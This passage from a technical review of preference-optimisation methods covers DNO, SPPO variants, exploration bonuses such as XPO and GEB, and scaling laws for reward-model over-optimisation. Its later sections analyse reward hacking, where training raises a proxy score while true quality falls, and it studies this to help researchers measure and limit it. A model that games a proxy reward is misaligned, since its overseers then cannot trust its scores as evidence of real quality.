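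For each prompt, the teacher, GPT-4o, scored its own answer and five from the student (the model in training) on a scale from 0 to 6. A chosen answer needed at least 5 points and a lead of 2 over the rejected answer, or a lead of 1 if the student's answer beat the teacher's. The smaller lead was meant to offset GPT-4o's tendency to rate its own answers highly. After the first round, Tsai and colleagues also reused some pairs from earlier rounds, a step they call look-back.

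They evaluated the models on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as both opponent and judge, so the results aren't comparable with the original DNO figures.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, LC win rate | 31.7% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 45.3% |
| Llama, characters per answer | 2,237 | 3,281 | 3,626 | 3,786 |
| Mistral, LC win rate | 6.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Mistral, characters per answer | 1,375 | 2,424 | 5,365 | 7,506 |

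The gains were larger than those from offline DPO, which reached 37.0% with Llama and 7.1% with Mistral. The trained Llama model also scored above Llama 3.1 70B Instruct (41.4%), although Tsai and colleagues did not compare the two directly. Against an older opponent, GPT-4-0613, DNO raised Llama's score from 49.6% to 70.2% and Mistral's from 18.4% to 38.2%. But offline DPO did better against that opponent than against GPT-4o, and its 66.4% with Llama was higher than DNO's score after either of the first two rounds.

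Answers became longer even though the rubric awarded a point for concision. By the third round, the average Mistral answer was more than five times its original length. About 5% of Llama's answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit, and some were cut off. The LC win rate adjusts for length, but Tsai and colleagues did not check whether the adjustment works for answers this long.

The student, Llama, also caught up with its teacher, GPT-4o, when GPT-4o rated both models' answers. In the first round, Llama's answers averaged 3.28 and GPT-4o's averaged 4.86. By the third, Llama's average was 0.26 higher. This was partly because the ratings for GPT-4o's answers fell, which could be due to harder prompts or to GPT-4o rating the answers relative to one another. In the final evaluation, Llama won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one.

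DNO does not need a proprietary model to score answers. With Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scoring them, the smaller Llama model reached 40.1%, achieving 62% of its gain with GPT-4o. With Mistral Large 2, the Mistral model reached 16.3%, achieving 82% of its gain with GPT-4o, though it made no progress after the first round. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs, so their claim covers only scoring.

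Starting with an extra SFT stage made little difference for Llama (44.9%) and hurt Mistral (12.6%). A full run with GPT-4o took about 126,000 calls to the model and 35 to 45 hours, with training on four A100 GPUs.

### Which parts of DNO matter?

Tsai and colleagues removed or changed parts of the procedure in a separate set of Llama runs. The raw win rate in the table is the score before the length adjustment.

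| Version | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher's answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always wins | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs in which the teacher wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No look-back | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Each change lowered the LC win rate by 6 to 9 points. The run without look-back started from an SFT model, so it is fairer to compare it with a matching run that kept look-back. That run scored 44.9%, which raises the loss to 10 points. The version in which the teacher always wins, which is SPIN's rule for forming pairs, did worse than versions that used the annotator's ratings. This is probably because it penalises the student's answers even when they are better than the teacher's, which happens more often in later rounds.

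The raw win rates support the full procedure much less. Three of the four altered versions are within a point of it, and those three have higher win rates than it against GPT-4-0613. The length adjustment normally lowers the scores of models that write long answers. Here it raised the score of the version with the longest answers and lowered three of the others by 4 to 7 points. The ablation results therefore depend on an adjustment that may be unreliable at these lengths.

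Other choices made less difference. Sampling one, three, five or seven answers per prompt gave LC win rates between 43.9% and 46.0%. In another set of runs, raising the required lead from 1 to 5 points cut the number of training pairs from about 149,000 to 1,800, but win rates stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%.

The learning rate mattered about as much as the parts in the table. Tsai and colleagues tried two rates, and the choice changed the win rate against GPT-4-0613 by 5 to 10 points. They chose between the rates after the first round of each experiment, and if they used the final benchmark to do so, the reported scores are somewhat optimistic. They tuned nothing else in their SPPO and online DPO baselines, which ended at 31.3% and 29.9%, below the 31.7% that the Llama model scored before this training. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusions about those two methods, but the results show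 how easily an under-tuned baseline can make a rival method look good.

These results come from single runs, so the variation between runs is unknown. GPT-4o was also the teacher, annotator, opponent and judge in the main experiments. Some of the measured gain may come from the students learning to write like GPT-4o, since judges tend to favour models trained on related models' output. The evaluation included no human judges and no test with cyclic preferences, which are the reason for using an equilibrium method.

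### Confident verdicts on near-identical answers

SPPO treats the estimated win rate as an exact target, so it depends on a preference model that predicts a win rate near 50% when two answers are equally good. Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that PairRM often doesn't. They turned the best and worst answers to each prompt into vectors with a small text-embedding model and measured how similar the vectors were. Even when the similarity was above 0.9, PairRM often predicted a clear winner. They found the same pattern with two other embedding models.

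With η = 1,000, such errors produce very strong training signals. Suppose an answer has an estimated win rate of 90% and a similarity of 0.95 to the rejected answer. SPPO's target for its log-ratio is 1,000 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 400, although the two answers may differ only in phrasing. The model may learn accidental features of the preferred wording, or errors in the preference model.

S-SPPO moves the win rate towards 50% as the similarity S increases:

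P_new = ½ + (1 − S) · (P̂ − ½).

In the example, the win rate becomes 52% and the target falls to 20. S-SPPO also penalises the model when its internal vectors for the chosen and rejected answers point in similar directions. This penalty is meant to keep the model able to tell answers apart now that similar pairs have weaker targets.

The adjusted preferences still define a valid game. Similarity is the same in both directions, so the two answers' adjusted chances of winning still add up to 1. However, the adjustment changes the equilibrium, and the penalty on internal vectors moves it a little further.

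| Final model | SPPO | S-SPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, first judge configuration | 28.5% | 30.8% |
| Mistral 7B, second judge configuration | 34.9% | 36.1% |
| Llama-3 8B, first judge configuration | 38.8% | 41.0% |
| Llama-3 8B, second judge configuration | 44.8% | 47.5% |

In the last of these comparisons, adjusting only the win rates gave 46.2%, and adding only the penalty on internal vectors gave 45.2%. The extra computation was negligible.

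The evidence that overconfidence makes SPPO unstable is weaker than the evidence that PairRM is overconfident. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, the Llama model trained with SPPO scored 31.0 after the first round and 29.8 after the third, while the one trained with S-SPPO rose from 30.0 to 31.5. SPPO's decline, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues call a "severe performance collapse", is only 1.2 points, and the same model's score on AlpacaEval 2 rose in every round.

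An embedding model can also miss small differences that matter, such as a minus sign in a calculation. When this happens, S-SPPO weakens a useful training signal but never reverses the preference. This did no visible harm on GSM8K, where the Llama model scored 78.9% with S-SPPO and 78.2% with SPPO.

### Staying close to the reference model

SPPO's loss compares the new model only with the one from the previous round, so small changes can accumulate until the model is far from where it started. When Tang and colleagues extended SPPO on Mistral from three rounds to nine, the third round still gave the best result, 29.2%.

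Regularised self-play policy optimisation (RSPO) adds a penalty to SPPO for moving away from the original reference model, and can measure that distance in several ways. Reverse KL is the usual KL penalty. Forward KL is averaged over the reference model's answers instead of the trained model's, and chi-squared divergence penalises large departures more heavily. The table gives LC win rates for Mistral and self-BLEU, which measures how much 16 answers to the same prompt overlap. A lower self-BLEU means more varied answers.

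| Penalty | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Self-BLEU after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 26.7% | 28.8% | 30.0% | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 25.5% | 32.3% | 34.2% | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 23.2% | 27.9% | 35.4% | 0.714 |

Reverse KL produced most of the improvement and the most varied answers. A stronger forward KL penalty made answers shorter but lowered the raw win rate. Combining the two gave Mistral its highest length-controlled win rate, while reverse KL alone worked best for the Llama and Gemma models.

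Adding the penalty improved Llama's score about as much as using a much larger preference model. Llama trained with RSPO and the 0.4-billion-parameter PairRM scored about the same as Llama trained with SPPO and an 8-billion-parameter preference model.

RSPO and S-SPPO address different weaknesses of SPPO, and neither paper tests the other's method. RSPO's 43.7% on Llama lies between S-SPPO's scores of 41.0% and 47.5% under its two judge configurations, so the published figures don't show which change helps more.

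## Can a model learn from answers it would rarely give?

Online and iterative DPO learn only from answers sampled from the current model, so they can miss a good answer that it rarely gives. This reliance on random sampling is called passive exploration. Deliberate exploration trains the model to try answers it would otherwise rarely give, usually by adding a term called an exploration bonus to the loss.

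In May 2024, three groups independently proposed very similar bonuses for DPO, in methods called XPO, SELM and VPO. There is a good theoretical reason to add such a bonus when the KL penalty is weak, but much less evidence that it improves language models.

### How passive exploration can fail

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that online DPO can miss a better answer for a very long time. For any β below about 0.087, they construct a problem in which online DPO has roughly a one-in-three chance of staying at least 1/8 short of the best penalised reward for

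½ · e^(1/(8β))

rounds, with one labelled pair per round. At β = 0.05 this is only about 6 rounds, but at β = 0.01 it is about 134,000.

The problem has one prompt and two answers, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of ½. The reference model gives A with probability e^(−1/(8β)), which is about 1 in 268,000 at β = 0.01. In nearly every round, the model therefore writes B twice. The two log-ratios are then equal, so DPO's loss is log 2 whatever the model's probabilities are. The gradient is therefore zero, and the model does not change.

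The model would do much better by always answering A. The KL penalty would be β · log(268,000) = 1/8, leaving a penalised reward of 0.875, compared with about 0.5 for the reference model. The same argument applies to iterative and offline DPO.

The result matters only when β is small compared with the differences in reward. With a strong penalty, the model would stay close to the reference model even if it had learned that A was better.

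### How XPO works

Exploratory preference optimisation (XPO) starts from the reference model and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, then sample one answer from the current model and a second answer, ỹ, from the reference model.
2. Ask an annotator which is better.
3. Add the pair to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Choose the next model to minimise α · Σ log π(ỹ) + the DPO loss on all the pairs.

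The sum covers every answer the reference model has given so far, and α sets the strength of the bonus. At the end, the developers keep the best model from all the rounds, which they can identify with validation data. With α = 0, XPO is online DPO except that one answer in each pair comes from the reference model.

The added term lowers the probability of the reference model's answers. To see why this encourages exploration, take the formula for the reward from DPO's derivation and solve it for β log Z(x), here called V(x):

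V(x) = r(x,ỹ) − β log( π(ỹ|x)/π_ref(ỹ|x) ).

V(x) is the highest penalised reward that any model could achieve on the prompt. It cancels out of DPO's loss, so preference pairs alone do not determine it. If the reward of ỹ stays the same, a lower π(ỹ|x) implies a higher V(x). At β = 0.1, for example, cutting the probability of ỹ to a tenth raises the implied V(x) by 0.23. Giving the usual answers little probability therefore amounts to assuming that better ones exist.

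Reinforcement learning theorists call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. Trying unfamiliar answers can lead the model to a better one. If they turn out to be worse, the new labels mark them as worse, and training with the DPO loss makes the model less likely to give them.

In the two-answer problem, the first pair is almost certainly B against B. DPO's loss is flat for this pair, so the bonus alone determines the update and lowers the probability of B. The only other answer is A, so the next pair will probably be A from the current model against B from the reference model, which is the comparison needed for training. A language model has far more alternatives, and most are worse than its usual answers, so lowering the probability of those answers doesn't by itself identify a good replacement.

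Xie and colleagues warn that drawing both answers from the current model can result in too little exploration when β is small, even if the reference model covers the good answers. Their proof allows the second answer to come from other sources, such as any fixed model.

### What the guarantee requires

Xie and colleagues prove that XPO gets within ε of the best penalised reward after a number of labelled pairs that grows roughly as

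C_cov · log|Π| / ε²,

where Π is the set of models that training could produce and |Π| is its size. Halving the remaining gap takes about four times as many labels.

C_cov, the coverability of Π, is the smallest number C for which a single distribution can give every answer at least 1/C of the probability that any model in Π gives it. In the two-answer problem, C_cov is at most 2, because a distribution can choose A and B equally often. The reference model covers the answers far less well, since a model that moves to A can make A up to 268,000 times as likely as the reference model does. Guarantees for passive methods depend on the reference model's coverage, while XPO's guarantee depends on the coverage of the best possible distribution, and nobody has to know what that distribution is.

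It is unclear how large C_cov is for a real language model. If training could make any one of N answers certain, C_cov would be at least N, and N is enormous for text. C_cov could be much smaller if the models in Π tend to give high probability to the same answers, or spread their probability widely.

The theorem also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, a set Π that contains the best model, and a limit on the size of every log-ratio. It requires exact minimisation in each round, but XPO's objective is not convex and probably becomes harder to minimise as β shrinks. The bound on the remaining gap contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards. If the best answer beats the worst 95% of the time, R is about 3 and the factor is about 400. Xie and colleagues say that this exponential dependence on R comes from the Bradley–Terry model and appears in all earlier guarantees of this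 kind.

### SELM and VPO

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, derive the bonus from a reward model. They look for one that fits the labels and also implies that some answers are much better than the reference model's. After the same substitution as in DPO, their method (SELM) minimises the DPO loss plus

αβ · average of log π(y|x), over answers y from the reference model.

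This is essentially XPO's bonus, but SELM replaces the reference model with the newly trained model after every round. In each round, it ranks one new answer per prompt alongside the two already in the data set, then trains on the best and worst of the three.

Value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO) begins with a similar idea. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, favour reward models under which the best achievable penalised reward is high. Under Bradley–Terry, however, adding a constant to every reward changes no preference, so this quantity could be made as high as one likes without learning anything. They remove the ambiguity by requiring the average reward to be zero over a fixed "calibration" distribution of answers. The term added to the loss is then

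αβ · average of log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ), over answers y from the calibration distribution.

For offline data, VPO reverses the sign of this term, which makes the model more cautious about answers outside the data.

VPO's guarantee is weaker than XPO's when β is small, which is where exploration matters most. VPO's guarantee assumes that the reward is a linear function of known features, and its bound contains a factor of e^(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward's parameters. With C = 1, this factor is about 163,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10^44 at β = 0.01. XPO's bound has no factor that grows exponentially in 1/β.

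### Did the bonuses help?

All three groups compared their methods with iterative DPO over three rounds. The table gives LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Only results for the same starting model are comparable.

| Starting model | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B after SFT | DPO | 23.27% | 23.68% | 27.33% |
| | XPO | 22.14% | 24.65% | 29.35% |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT and one round of DPO | DPO | 20.53% | 22.12% | 22.19% |
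| | SELM | 20.52% | 21.84% | 24.25% |
| | VPO | 22.53% | 21.84% | 22.15% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 30.89% | 33.91% | 33.17% |
| | SELM | 31.09% | 33.53% | 34.67% |

In the third round, XPO also led DPO on Arena-Hard (27.2 against 24.9) and on GSM8K (75.97 against 72.93). But Xie and colleagues caution that changing the random seed can change the win rates on the two chat benchmarks by 3 to 4 points, more than XPO's lead on either.

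XPO's experiment also departed from its theory. Both answers in each pair came from the current model, despite the warning about this. The experiment used β = 0.1, which is outside the range of the lower bound for online DPO. α was zero in the third round, so XPO trained with the ordinary DPO loss in the round where its lead was largest. If the bonus helped, it did so through its effects on the first two rounds, such as producing models that wrote more useful answers for the annotator to compare.

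A simpler way to explore is to sample more answers. Xie and colleagues tested a published model that had the same starting point but was trained with DPO on the best and worst of eight answers per prompt. Its LC win rate was 31.7%, higher than XPO's, but it scored only 23.1 on Arena-Hard. Its training used four times as many generated answers as XPO's.

SELM's comparison is fairer to DPO than many, because Zhang, Yu and colleagues tuned the settings for iterative DPO and then reused them for SELM. On Zephyr, SELM leads DPO by 2.06 points; most of the 16.24-point gain they report comes from ordinary preference training. On Llama, SELM's final model is only 0.76 points above DPO's best round. A very small bonus weight, α, gave results close to DPO's, and a large one made training less effective.

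VPO matched DPO on Zephyr, but Cen and colleagues took the DPO figures from the SELM paper instead of running their own baseline. They did run an online DPO baseline for a summarisation task with small PaLM 2 models. On that task, VPO's win rate against the SFT model fluctuated more than online DPO's but ended higher, and a larger bonus gave VPO a larger advantage in direct comparisons.

### Do the bonuses favour familiar answers?

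Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the theory behind these bonuses does not produce exploration. They define an optimistic bonus as one that raises an answer's probability more strongly the less often the answer has been sampled. In practice, they measure rarity by the answer's probability under the reference model.

They then examine a bonus equal to the best achievable penalised reward, β log Z. When DPO's implicit reward replaces the reward, Z becomes the average of π/π_ref over answers sampled from the reference model. That average equals the sum of π over all answers, which is 1, so the bonus is β log 1 = 0 and has no effect.

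Other penalties, such as forward KL, make the problem worse. If forward KL replaces the usual KL penalty, the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference model's answers. This average is highest when the two models are identical, so the bonus discourages the model from moving away from answers the reference model tends to give.

The objection applies more to the idealised bonus than to the methods as implemented. The bonus vanishes because the substitution drops the constant in the reward. Cen and colleagues had already identified the ambiguity in this constant and removed it by calibration, and SELM avoids it by measuring rewards relative to those of the reference model's answers. Both methods retain a term that lowers the log-probability of familiar answers, the opposite of the forward-KL bonus. Li and colleagues accept that the implemented bonuses work and show that they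 satisfy the new definition. They do object that VPO's experiments use rejected answers in place of samples from the calibration distribution, even though rejected answers need not have an average reward of zero.

Their remedy, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), is a way to construct bonuses that meet the definition under a family of penalties. With the usual KL penalty, the bonus can be the average of −π(y), 1/π(y) or arctanh(1 − π(y)) over the reference model's answers. All three rise as familiar answers become less likely. In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected answers, so that it doesn't lower the probability of the chosen ones.

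They also retested the earlier methods over three rounds, with the same prompts and annotator for all. The table gives win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts, using the usual KL penalty.

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Llama-3-8B after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.42% | 73.11% |
| SELM | 77.56% | 74.19% |
| XPO | 79.71% | 72.40% |
| VPO | 78.57% | 71.61% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.71–81.00% | 74.34–74.98% |

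SELM, XPO and VPO beat DPO in three of their six comparisons and lost the other three, with no difference above 1.5 points, as we would expect if the earlier bonuses had little effect. GEB beat DPO in all six of its comparisons, but Li and colleagues report results at the best-performing bonus weight, a setting that DPO doesn't have. On AlpacaEval 2, the three versions scored between 24.90% and 28.27%, against 25.72% for DPO.

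GEB made the trained model write more answers to which the reference model gives low probability, but the variety of wording hardly changed. The share of two-word sequences that were distinct was 0.270 with DPO and between 0.269 and 0.274 with GEB.

### Tracking which comparisons are missing

An answer can be common under the reference model and still have been compared with few others. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore base their bonus on the comparisons already collected. Their method, DEPO, represents each answer by averaging a frozen language model's internal vectors over the answer's tokens and then compressing the result. A pair's vector ψ is the difference between its two answers' vectors. The uncertainty about a pair is proportional to

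√( ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ ),

where V is λ times the identity matrix plus the sum of ψψᵀ over all past pairs. Suppose λ = 1 and ψ has length 1. If 99 past pairs had exactly this vector, the square root is 0.1. If all past pairs had vectors at right angles to it, the square root is 1.

DEPO adds this uncertainty, after scaling, to an answer's implicit reward, passes the total through the S-shaped function σ, and trains the model to increase the result. Because σ is steepest at zero, the effect of the uncertainty depends on the answer's implicit reward. For an answer with an implicit reward of 0, an uncertainty of 1 reduces the slope from 0.25 to 0.20, which weakens the push towards that answer. For an answer with an implicit reward of −3, the same uncertainty raises the slope from 0.045 to 0.105. The uncertainty therefore helps most in the case DEPO is meant to correct, where training has already made an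 answer much less likely, perhaps after only a few unfavourable labels.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues report consistent improvements over earlier exploration methods. Their theory predicts faster learning than the usual worst-case bounds do, but only if the pairs sampled during training keep covering every direction in the vector space, which is close to assuming that exploration has already succeeded.

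### How much must the reference model already cover?

With a strong enough KL penalty, a bonus may be unnecessary. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best penalised model gives each answer between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β) times the reference model's probability. The reference model then gives at least occasionally any answer that the best model gives often, so ordinary sampling will find it.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) turn this observation into a guarantee in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. In each round, their algorithm fits a preference model to all the labels so far and computes the best policy under that model, without any bonus for uncertainty. It then compares an answer from that policy with one from the reference model. The total shortfall over T rounds grows only with log T, whereas an earlier analysis that relied on optimism implied growth with √T. The result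 covers Bradley–Terry preferences and general preferences; for the latter, the target is the regularised equilibrium.

The bound also contains a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 10^43 at β = 0.01. This agrees with the two-answer problem, in which passive exploration fails only when β is small, and with Nan and colleagues' earlier result on iterative methods.

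The penalty also limits what exploration can achieve. At β = 0.1 and with rewards between 0 and 1, an answer that the reference model gives once in a billion attempts has a probability of at most about 1 in 45,000 in the best penalised model. The same limit applies to the combined probability of a whole class of answers, such as all correct proofs of a theorem. An exploration bonus might help the annotator see one such answer, but making these answers common would require a weaker penalty, larger differences in reward or a better reference model.

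An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that bonuses help more when good answers are uncommon. They started with 17,000 mathematics problems and removed about 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts. They trained the model on the rest, using pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, as judged by a program. The table shows how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

| Test | DPO | GEB, three versions |
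|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8–93.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |

These gains are much larger than those on chat benchmarks. Counting the best of 16 attempts rewards a model for varying its answers, so the typical answer may have improved less. Every training pair also included a correct answer, so problems with no correct answer available couldn't be used for training. The experiment therefore shows that a bonus can help with answers the model seldom gives, but doesn't test it on answers the model would almost never give.

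## What does a reward-model win rate show?

A reward-model win rate is the share of prompts on which a reward model scores one model's answer above another's. A preference model can also make this comparison, and either costs far less than collecting human judgements. A high win rate shows that a method produces answers the scoring model rates higher. Whether people would also prefer them depends on how accurately the scoring model ranks those particular answers, and training can make its rankings less accurate.

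Counting wins also ignores how far apart the scores are. Suppose model A's answer scores 0.1 above model B's on 60% of prompts and 3 below on the rest. A's win rate is 60%. But under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer has a 52.5% chance of being preferred when it leads by 0.1 and a 4.7% chance when it trails by 3, so A's average chance is 33%.

### Where the evaluator comes from

When the evaluator is also the model that labelled the training pairs, a high win rate shows that training did what it was set up to do, but the evaluator's mistakes raise the score as much as real improvements do. PairRM labelled the data for SPPO and was also a judge in one of that paper's comparisons. Wu and colleagues found that models trained with iterative DPO and IPO tended to get worse on other benchmarks as they were optimised towards PairRM's score.

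A separate evaluator is a better test because the trained model has had no chance to exploit that evaluator's particular errors. This advantage is smaller if developers trained the evaluator and the annotator on similar data, since both may then make the same mistakes, such as overrating long answers.

Researchers can also run a simulation in which the score from one large reward model, the "gold" model, is defined as true quality, so they can measure the true quality of any answer. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and the researchers train a "proxy" reward model on the labels and optimise a language model against the proxy. Fisch and colleagues' experiment on length bias worked in a similar way. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, warn that the results may not carry over to people, because reward models have much in common with one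 another. A gold model also leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want.

### How a rising score can hide falling quality

Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the proxy score after true quality has peaked. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer ranks first. The mistake is hard to notice before training, when the model gives the worst answer only 2% of the time and each of the other two 49% of the time.

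The table applies the formula for the best penalised model to these numbers.

| Penalty weight β | Best answer | Middle answer | Worst answer | Average proxy score | Average acceptability | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.617 | 0.861 | 0.55 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |

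At first, the model mostly replaces the middle answer with the best one, and the proxy ranks those two correctly. Once the middle answer is nearly gone, the model can raise its score further only by giving the worst answer more often.

Gao and colleagues attribute this fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, but the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores well beyond the point where length helps. Random error in the proxy would not produce the fall. If the proxy score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, quality would rise half as much as the score and never fall.

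### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they held out a tenth of them. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy using PPO and, separately, best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

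With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b·log d) for PPO.

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 (a KL of about 6), and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (a KL of about 10). Larger proxies had a smaller b, so quality declined less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

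The KL penalty let PPO reach a higher proxy score at a given KL distance from the initial policy, but not a higher gold score, so its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate proxy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They tried DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven penalty weights each. In place of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the data set. With all three losses, this win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. Under weak penalties, most runs performed best after a quarter of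 one pass through the data.

IPO was less prone to this than DPO or SLiC, and generally stayed closer to the reference model at the same penalty weight. At 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline, which supports the case for IPO's finite target. Its developers had tested that target only on bandit problems. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference model and deteriorated almost immediately. Correcting for length did not eliminate the problem, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

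More recent work asks how far a given amount of preference data can take a model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the gain in true reward is at most

s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, s is the standard deviation of the true rewards, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A KL budget of K lets a model do roughly as well as picking the best of e^K answers, and the best of n normally distributed rewards is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. But M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, so the labels cannot support a better choice than the best of those. Beyond a KL of about log(pM), the model risks over-optimising.

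Because of the logarithm, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37% when p = 1. The proof treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside the pair, whereas a real reward model generalises to other answers.

The experimental results nevertheless fit the predicted shape. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and recorded the highest gold reward reached with each proxy. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula remains uncertain. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training language models against the proxies, and they leave policy training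 and human preferences to future work.

The problem remains relevant in practice. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still uses preference reward models as the main reward for open-ended tasks.

### Why one point is not enough

Quality rises and then falls as a model moves further from its starting point, so the better of two methods can depend on how far each model has moved. In an invented example, a model that has moved a distance d gains d(1 − 0.25d) in true quality under method A and d(0.7 − 0.1d) under method B, while its proxy score rises by d under A and 0.7d under B.

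| KL distance (d²) | True gain, A | True gain, B | Proxy gain, A | Proxy gain, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 0.00 | 1.20 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

A is better if the model has to stay close to the reference model, but B is better if it can move further. B's peak is higher than A's, so B can still do better even if A is stopped at its peak. The proxy scores A higher at every distance, so a win rate from the proxy would never show that B becomes better further from the reference model.

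Reporting one model per method amounts to choosing one row for A and one for B, and papers often don't say which rows. Using the same β for both methods does not put them in the same row, as IPO's smaller distances show. It is fairer to train each method at several penalty weights, save models during training, and plot quality against KL distance.

Such a curve shows how much quality a method delivers for a given departure from the reference model, but not how strongly the method has optimised the proxy. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise. Some changes to a model increase the KL without affecting any reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods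 looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak.

### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better model?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of labelled response pairs that it ranks correctly. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found only a weak positive link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the language model trained with it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models of quite different quality.

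One reason is that accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO make answers more likely if they score above the model's average, so each update changes the model very little when all the likely answers score about the same. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if the variance of its scores is low enough.

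The test used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a separate reward model as the ground truth. The table shows four of the reward models used for training, with the scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy on the Pythia model's answers | Accuracy on the data set's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the Pythia model's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
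| Trained on the data set's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the Pythia model's own answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations cover only six reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because quality levels off sooner under an inaccurate reward model and may then fall.

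This objection applies to methods that use the size of the reward. If an annotator only marks the higher-scoring answer as the winner, compressing the scores changes none of the labels, so DPO would train on the same data. Best-of-n also depends only on the order of the scores, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

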